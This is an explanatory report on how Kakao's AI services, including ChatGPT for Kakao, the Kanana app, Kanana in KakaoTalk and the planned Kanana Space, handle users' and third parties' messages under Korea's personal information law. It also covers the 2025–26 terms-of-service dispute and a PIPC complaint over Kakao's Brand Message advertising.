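OpenAI may use conversations and files from personal ChatGPT accounts, free or paid, to improve its models unless the user turns off a "model improvement" setting, according to 최 (2026), in *업무 위탁 개인 정보, AI가 학습했다면 위법 소지...활용 범위 명확히 해야* ("Possible violation if an AI has trained on entrusted personal information"). If ChatGPT for Kakao follows the same rule, training is on by default and users have to opt out. Kakao and OpenAI may have agreed on something stricter, as they did for the Kanana app. But the PIPC reviewed the Kanana app, and its conditions do not automatically apply to another service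 involving the same two companies. Until the terms are clear, it would be prudent for users to look for the setting before they enter anything private.

When someone pastes a friend's message into ChatGPT, the friend has no setting to turn off training on it. Cho Soo-young, a law professor at Sookmyung Women's University, examines a similar problem in an analysis that the Korea Internet & Security Agency published in December 2026. She considers companies that put customers' information, such as records of support calls or job applications, into an outside AI service. The customers gave their details to the company, so they have no account with the AI provider and cannot refuse training there.

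According to 최's analysis, the provider can count as a contractor while it only carries out the company's requests, but if it trains its own models on the text, the transfer can become third-party provision. The company must then tell customers who is receiving their data and why, and obtain their consent unless it has another legal basis. If it does neither, the company may have broken the law or owe damages, even though the provider did the training.

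Under this analysis, sending the same text to the same AI provider can be lawful or unlawful depending on the company's account and contract. Cho therefore advises companies to rule out training in their contracts. The PIPC also issued guidance this year telling generative AI services to disclose in their privacy policies whether they train on what users enter and how users can refuse.

Cho's scholarly analysis does not bind a court, but it is consistent with the PIPC's statement in the Kakao Pay case that a transfer is no longer entrustment once the recipient takes on its own responsibility for the data. Under the Kakao Pay ruling, a recipient can also fall outside entrustment because it is working for someone else.

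On this view, the arrangement for the Kanana app looks like entrustment, provided OpenAI kept none of the data. ChatGPT for Kakao is harder to classify. If users deal directly with OpenAI under its terms, Kakao may not be handing over their prompts in the legal sense, and the users' agreement with OpenAI matters most. If Kakao collects the prompts and passes them on, it would need a legal basis for any training OpenAI does with them.

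### The end of the Kanana app

On 15 September 2026, Kakao notified users that it would close the Kanana app and its PC version on 15 October, according to 유 (2026), in *카카오, AI 앱 '카나나' 내달 15일 종료···카카오톡 중심 AI로 전환* ("Kakao to close its AI app Kanana on the 15th of next month and shift to AI centred on KakaoTalk"). The app had been in public beta since May 2025. Kakao said it would concentrate on KakaoTalk and its other main AI services, using the technical capabilities and user feedback it had gained from the app.

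"Data backup" is a keyword of 유's article, so Kakao probably told users something about saving their data before the closure. Backing up data doesn't remove the original from Kakao's servers. Kakao's general retention rule should have led it to destroy most of the stored conversations, since their purpose ended with the app. How the rule applies is less clear for conversations that users had agreed to let Kakao use for training, because Kakao could argue that the training purpose continued after the app closed.

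"User feedback" most naturally means opinions about the app, and is hard to read as an admission that Kakao is using people's conversations to build KakaoTalk's AI. Kakao could settle the question by saying whether it ever trained a model on conversations from the Kanana app and whether it still uses any such model.

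## The terms-of-service dispute and AI inside KakaoTalk, 2025 to 2026

Kakao closed the Kanana app to focus on AI in KakaoTalk, where many users already suspected the company of wanting to read their chats. In 2025 Kakao had introduced a rule against violent extremist content, which critics saw as permission to monitor private conversations. The worry was understandable, because such a rule is hard to enforce without reading messages. Kakao replied that it does not look at conversations and acts only on messages that users report.

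Kakao's *Operation Policy* (2025), in force since 6 December 2025, supports that reply. Users can report messages in open chat and messages from people who are not their KakaoTalk friends. They can't report a friend's message in an ordinary, team or secret chat, so Kakao has little means of applying the rule among friends. But the policy is about moderation and doesn't settle whether software may read the same chats to summarise them, suggest a restaurant or train a model.

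### Kanana in KakaoTalk

On 23 September 2025 Kakao (2025) announced Kanana in KakaoTalk, an assistant that follows the user's conversations and can suggest, unprompted, a calendar entry, a booking, a purchase or something to look up. If a woman tells her brother that their mother's operation is on Tuesday, the assistant might offer to put the date in his calendar. Selected testers got access from mid-October. By September 2026 Kakao was giving free emoticons to people who signed up, according to 유 (2026) in *카카오톡 AI가 먼저 말을 건다···챗GPT와 다른 길 가는 '카나나'* ("KakaoTalk's AI speaks first").

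The assistant uses Kanana Nano, a small model that runs on the phone, so it can process the sister's message without Kakao receiving a copy. Kakao said it had chosen on-device AI under a "Privacy First" principle.

That protection weakens when the user accepts a suggestion. A phone can't book a table or buy flowers without sending at least the date and the order to a server. An order for flowers to a hospital ward on Tuesday reveals much of what the sister wrote, even if the server never receives her message. 유 reports that Kakao hopes to make money by connecting the assistant to orders, bookings and payments, so such requests are likely to be common if the product succeeds.

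Kakao's on-device promise also applied only to Kanana in KakaoTalk. In the announcement, Kakao listed chat summaries, call summaries and call recording as separate uses of its models. This suggests that the summaries run on servers, although Kakao did not say where they run. Someone who has heard that "Kanana runs on the phone" could easily assume that the summaries do too.

Kakao's servers can't read secret chats, but an AI model on the phone could, because the phone decrypts each message for the user. Keeping such a model out of secret chats therefore depends on how Kakao designs the app, not on the encryption.

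Kakao said in December 2025 that it would ask for separate consent if services such as Kanana in KakaoTalk needed additional personal data. In February 2026 it added that people who refused to let it collect their usage records and patterns would lose only the AI services that depend on that data, such as Kanana. Kanana therefore apparently needs usage records as well as the chats it reads on the phone. Kakao could receive those records even if the text of the chats never left the device.

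All of this concerns the person who turns the assistant on. Kakao's announcement doesn't mention asking the other people in the chat, or letting them keep their messages away from a friend's assistant. As long as everything stays on the brother's phone, his sister loses little, since he could have read her message and filled in his calendar himself. She loses more once a request based on her words reaches Kakao, because only he agreed to that. Scatter Lab's dating app also lacked the other person's consent, on a much larger scale.

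### The December 2025 terms

Kakao revised its integrated terms and its terms for individual services in December 2025, effective 4 February 2026. The most disputed sentence allowed Kakao to "mechanically analyze and summarize service usage history and usage patterns" for personalised content recommendations and advertisements.

"Usage history" would normally mean a log of which features someone opened and when, but the sentence did not exclude what they wrote. "Summarize" also fits a conversation better than a log of clicks, and Kakao had announced AI summaries of unread chatrooms that September. Some users accused Kakao of trying to collect too much, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Revises Terms Ahead of AI Service Launch*.

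Kakao answered that nothing had expanded, because its privacy policy already covered the analysis of usage records and existing services had collected them with users' consent. The older English text of Kakao's *Privacy Policy* partly supports this. It lists the history of service use among the data required for an account, and customised recommendations among the purposes. The new sentence therefore probably gave Kakao less than critics feared. The defence is still awkward, since many of the people who objected had apparently agreed to the practice years before without noticing.

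The sentence did not mention AI training. It could have covered training recommendation systems, which learn from usage records such as which videos people finish. But those systems are very different from a language model trained on the text of people's chats, and the sentence is poor evidence that Kakao planned to build such a model.

Another new passage stated that Kakao's services may include AI-based ones, and that Kakao will notify users and label the results when an AI generates them. Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance when a product runs on generative or "high-impact" AI. The new passage does not give Kakao any data, but it is of limited use to anyone worried about training, because users cannot learn from a label on an AI-written summary what happened to the messages afterwards.

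The terms also counted users as having accepted if they did not refuse within seven days of the effective date. Users who disagreed could end the contract. Critics said this made it impossible in practice to use Kakao without agreeing. Kakao replied that the wording came from the Fair Trade Commission's standard terms and that most companies use it.

The seven-day rule was not new. Kakao had the same rule in terms that expired in October 2022, which also promised at least 15 days' notice of changes, or 30 days if a change would hurt users. But when the Fair Trade Commission issues a model clause, it does not approve everything a company adds to its contract by that method. Neither the commission nor the PIPC is known to have ruled on Kakao's revision.

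Agreeing to a contract is different from consenting to the use of personal information. The PIPC refused to treat logging in under Scatter Lab's privacy policies as consent to the use of data for Iruda, and silence is weaker evidence of consent than logging in. Kakao itself said that the terms gave it no automatic authority to collect data, and that PIPA would require separate consent before it collected usage records or patterns.

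Kakao has the stronger legal argument, but the critics were right about the choice users faced. Someone who disliked one sentence of the terms had to accept it or leave KakaoTalk, which is hard when nearly everyone they know uses it. Kakao's promise to seek separate consent also applies only where the law requires consent. PIPA permits some additional uses of data and some research on pseudonymised data without consent, so the promise does not rule out training under those exceptions.

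### The supposed deadline of 11 February

The seven days ended on 11 February 2026. From about 4 February, posts and short YouTube videos warned that Kakao would start collecting usage records without consent on the 11th. They told users to switch off their consent for Kakao to collect location data, additional profile information and delivery addresses, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If You Don't Refuse by the 11th, You Can't Use KakaoTalk*.

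Financial News reported that turning off those three items did not reject the new terms, and that people who followed this advice only lost conveniences such as Kakao Map, birthday reminders and saved addresses for gifts. The central claim was also wrong, because the passing of a date could not count as the consent that PIPA requires.

Kakao also denied that people who refused the data collection would be unable to use KakaoTalk. This denial covered only people who refused the collection of usage records, who would lose only certain AI services. For people who rejected the terms as a whole, the terms did provide for ending the contract. The rumour confused these two kinds of refusal, and Kakao's wording had made them easy to confuse.

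On the 11th Kakao said it would delete the sentence about analysing and summarising usage history, to prevent misunderstanding. It would keep the passage on AI services and labels. It planned to put the new text into effect on 21 February.

The deletion probably reassured people more than it changed Kakao's practice. According to Kakao, the privacy policy already covered the analysis, so removing a sentence from the terms would not stop it. The announced deletion also did not include the seven-day rule.

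### What Kakao tells users about training

최 reported on the PIPC's 2026 guidance about disclosing AI training and explaining how to refuse it. Following this guidance would require more of Kakao than anything raised in the dispute over its terms of service.

The English version of Kakao's policy contains neither disclosure. Apart from the general aim of developing new services, the listed purpose closest to AI training is "voice-recognition enhancing", and the list has no equivalent for the text of chats. However, this version is several years older than the guidance, so it is weak evidence of whether Kakao complies today.

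The terms that expired in 2022 gave Kakao a permanent licence to content that people posted on its services, and let Kakao and its affiliates use some posts for research and development. The licence continued after someone closed their account. "Posts" more naturally means public comments and shared content, but the definition covered text and photos, so it could be read to include messages. Either way, a copyright licence does not replace the legal basis that PIPA requires for using personal information.

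Kakao's clearest assurance is still its statement, in the published descriptions of the Kanana-2 models, that it trained them on no Kakao user data. Developers read those descriptions, but the people whose messages are at issue mostly don't. Kakao would address their concerns far better if it put the same statement in its privacy policy and extended it to the models that run in KakaoTalk.

Even full compliance with the guidance would not cover the sister, whose message becomes input when her brother taps the summary button. Only he controls the setting, as he would if he pasted her message into ChatGPT.

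### Kanana Space and Project Mosaic

Kakao's planned assistant would make this problem larger. On 13 October 2026 Kakao presented Kanana Space, which users open by swiping the KakaoTalk screen with two fingers. Ryan, a Kakao cartoon character, then appears and takes requests by voice or text. The assistant can send messages, manage a calendar, search the web and change KakaoTalk's settings. Kakao wants it to eventually order goods, make bookings and transfer money too.

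In one demonstration, a user asked for a round-up of work messages. Ryan answered that a reply was due in a project room by 11 o'clock, after a check of the final file, and pointed the user to a summary from a sales team's room, according to 정 (2026), in *카카오 "AI로 다음 10년도 연결"⋯'말하면 척척' 카톡 AI 비서 12월 시범 운영* ("KakaoTalk AI assistant to begin trial in December"). To give that answer, the assistant must draw on other people's messages in several rooms. The user would still have to approve important steps such as sending a message or paying.

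Kakao no longer relies on the phone alone. Its strategy is to handle requests on the device where it can and connect more complex tasks to large models, as 정 (2026) reported in *"15년간 세상 연결한 카톡, AI로 확장"⋯카카오, 신규 AI 서비스·대거 공개* ("Kakao unveils new AI services"). Large models need servers, so a summary of dozens of busy chat rooms could be produced either on the phone or on a server. The difference matters a good deal to the colleagues whose messages are included.

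To support the assistant, Kakao is preparing Project Mosaic, a system to connect a user's scattered memories and experiences into context that several AI agents can share. Each agent would get only the information it needs, within limits the user sets. Song Jae-ha, Kakao's chief technology officer, gave the example of someone who buys children's shoes for a nephew. The AI should not conclude that the buyer likes children's shoes, so the system would separate facts from interpretations and record the source and date of each.

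In the brother's case, the fact would be that his sister asked for 300,000 won, and the interpretation would be that she is short of money. Separating the two should give him better answers but does little for her, because the system could still store both under his account.

When the AI remembers facts, it is not being trained on them, although the stored facts could later become training data. Chung Shin-a, Kakao's chief executive, said users could choose what the AI remembers. Song said agents would act only within what the user had agreed to, but neither commitment gives the other people in the chat a say.

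These are still plans. Kakao intended to begin a closed test of Kanana Space with selected applicants in December 2026. It took the Kanana app to the PIPC before launch, and the case for doing the same with an assistant that draws on ordinary KakaoTalk chats is at least as strong.

### The Brand Message complaint

The day before that presentation, the Seoul YMCA, a civic group, filed a complaint with the PIPC about Brand Message, Kakao's service for sending companies' advertisements through KakaoTalk. The complaint concerns advertising, not AI training, and does not allege that Kakao read anyone's chats. But it depends on whether Kakao may use data that people provided for messaging for other purposes, which also matters for AI training.

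Kakao launched Brand Message in May 2025. Its earlier service mainly reached people who had added a company's KakaoTalk channel. Brand Message also lets a company reach customers who never added its channel but have agreed to receive its advertising. The company supplies their phone numbers, and Kakao matches the numbers to accounts in its user database.

The YMCA argues that users gave Kakao their numbers for basic messaging, so using them to target other companies' advertisements violates Article 18 of PIPA. It also accuses Kakao of recording who views and clicks on the advertisements and sharing this with advertisers without consent. Lee (2026), in *Civic group files complaint against Kakao over alleged privacy law violations*, reported the allegations without a reply from Kakao and noted that nobody had independently verified them. The group wants users to be able to refuse all Brand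 Messages at once and asked the PIPC to consider suspending the service if the problems continue.

Kakao could argue that it is only delivering messages, since the customer agreed to hear from the shop and nobody can deliver a message addressed to a phone number without finding out whose number it is. Kakao's guide also requires advertisers to submit the screen on which customers gave their consent, according to 안 (2026), *카톡 '브랜드메시지' 스팸 신고 9.5만건…"광고 동의 체계 점검해야"* ("95,000 spam reports over KakaoTalk's Brand Message").

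That argument depends on the shop having obtained valid consent, and often it hadn't. The media regulator imposed 22 administrative fines over Brand Message advertising in 2026, up from two the year before. In 18 of those cases, the sender had not asked for separate consent for each medium, such as text messages and KakaoTalk. None of the fines were against Kakao. The delivery argument also applies less well to data on views and clicks, since a message can be delivered without anyone reporting whether it was opened or clicked. Much depends on whether advertisers receive totals or a record for each person, because totals would probably not be personal information.

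People reported Brand Message spam 94,947 times from January to July 2026, against 37,169 times in the last seven months of 2025. The Citizens' Coalition for Economic Justice, another civic group, pointed out that there were about 44.8 million cases of ordinary text-message spam in 2025, 339 times the combined Brand Message figure, according to 정 (2026), in *경실련 "광고성 스팸 문자, 카톡의 339배⋯개인정보 처리 실태 전수조사해야"* ("Spam texts 339 times KakaoTalk's"). The group wants the government to examine the whole market by one standard. The comparison is uneven because the Brand Message figure counts only reports about one company's product, while the text-message figure covers all text messages and includes automatic detections as well as reports. Still, the group has a fair point that a customer's number deserves the same protection however the advertisement is sent.

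The PIPC had started looking into Brand Message before the YMCA complained. Its investigators inspected Kakao on site in late September, and their questions included how Kakao uses personal information to identify recipients, according to Newsway's *카카오 '브랜드 메시지' 개인정보 논란···개보위 현장조사* (2026) ("PIPC inspects Kakao over Brand Message").

In parliament on 22 October, Lee Hoon-ki, a Democratic Party lawmaker, called for sanctions over the service. Kim Jong-cheol, who chairs the media regulator, answered that separate rules apply to KakaoTalk and to advertisers, and that Kakao was meeting its duties in relation to the advertisers, according to 서 (2026), in *[국감 2026] "휴대폰 부숴버리고 싶다"…쿠팡 '납치광고'에 방미통위 "제재 심의 단계"* ("Media regulator on 'hijacking ads'"). He added that his agency was considering changes to the law. His answer helps Kakao on the rules about sending advertisements, but the PIPA question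 is for the PIPC to decide. The PIPC was not known to have announced a result by early December 2026.
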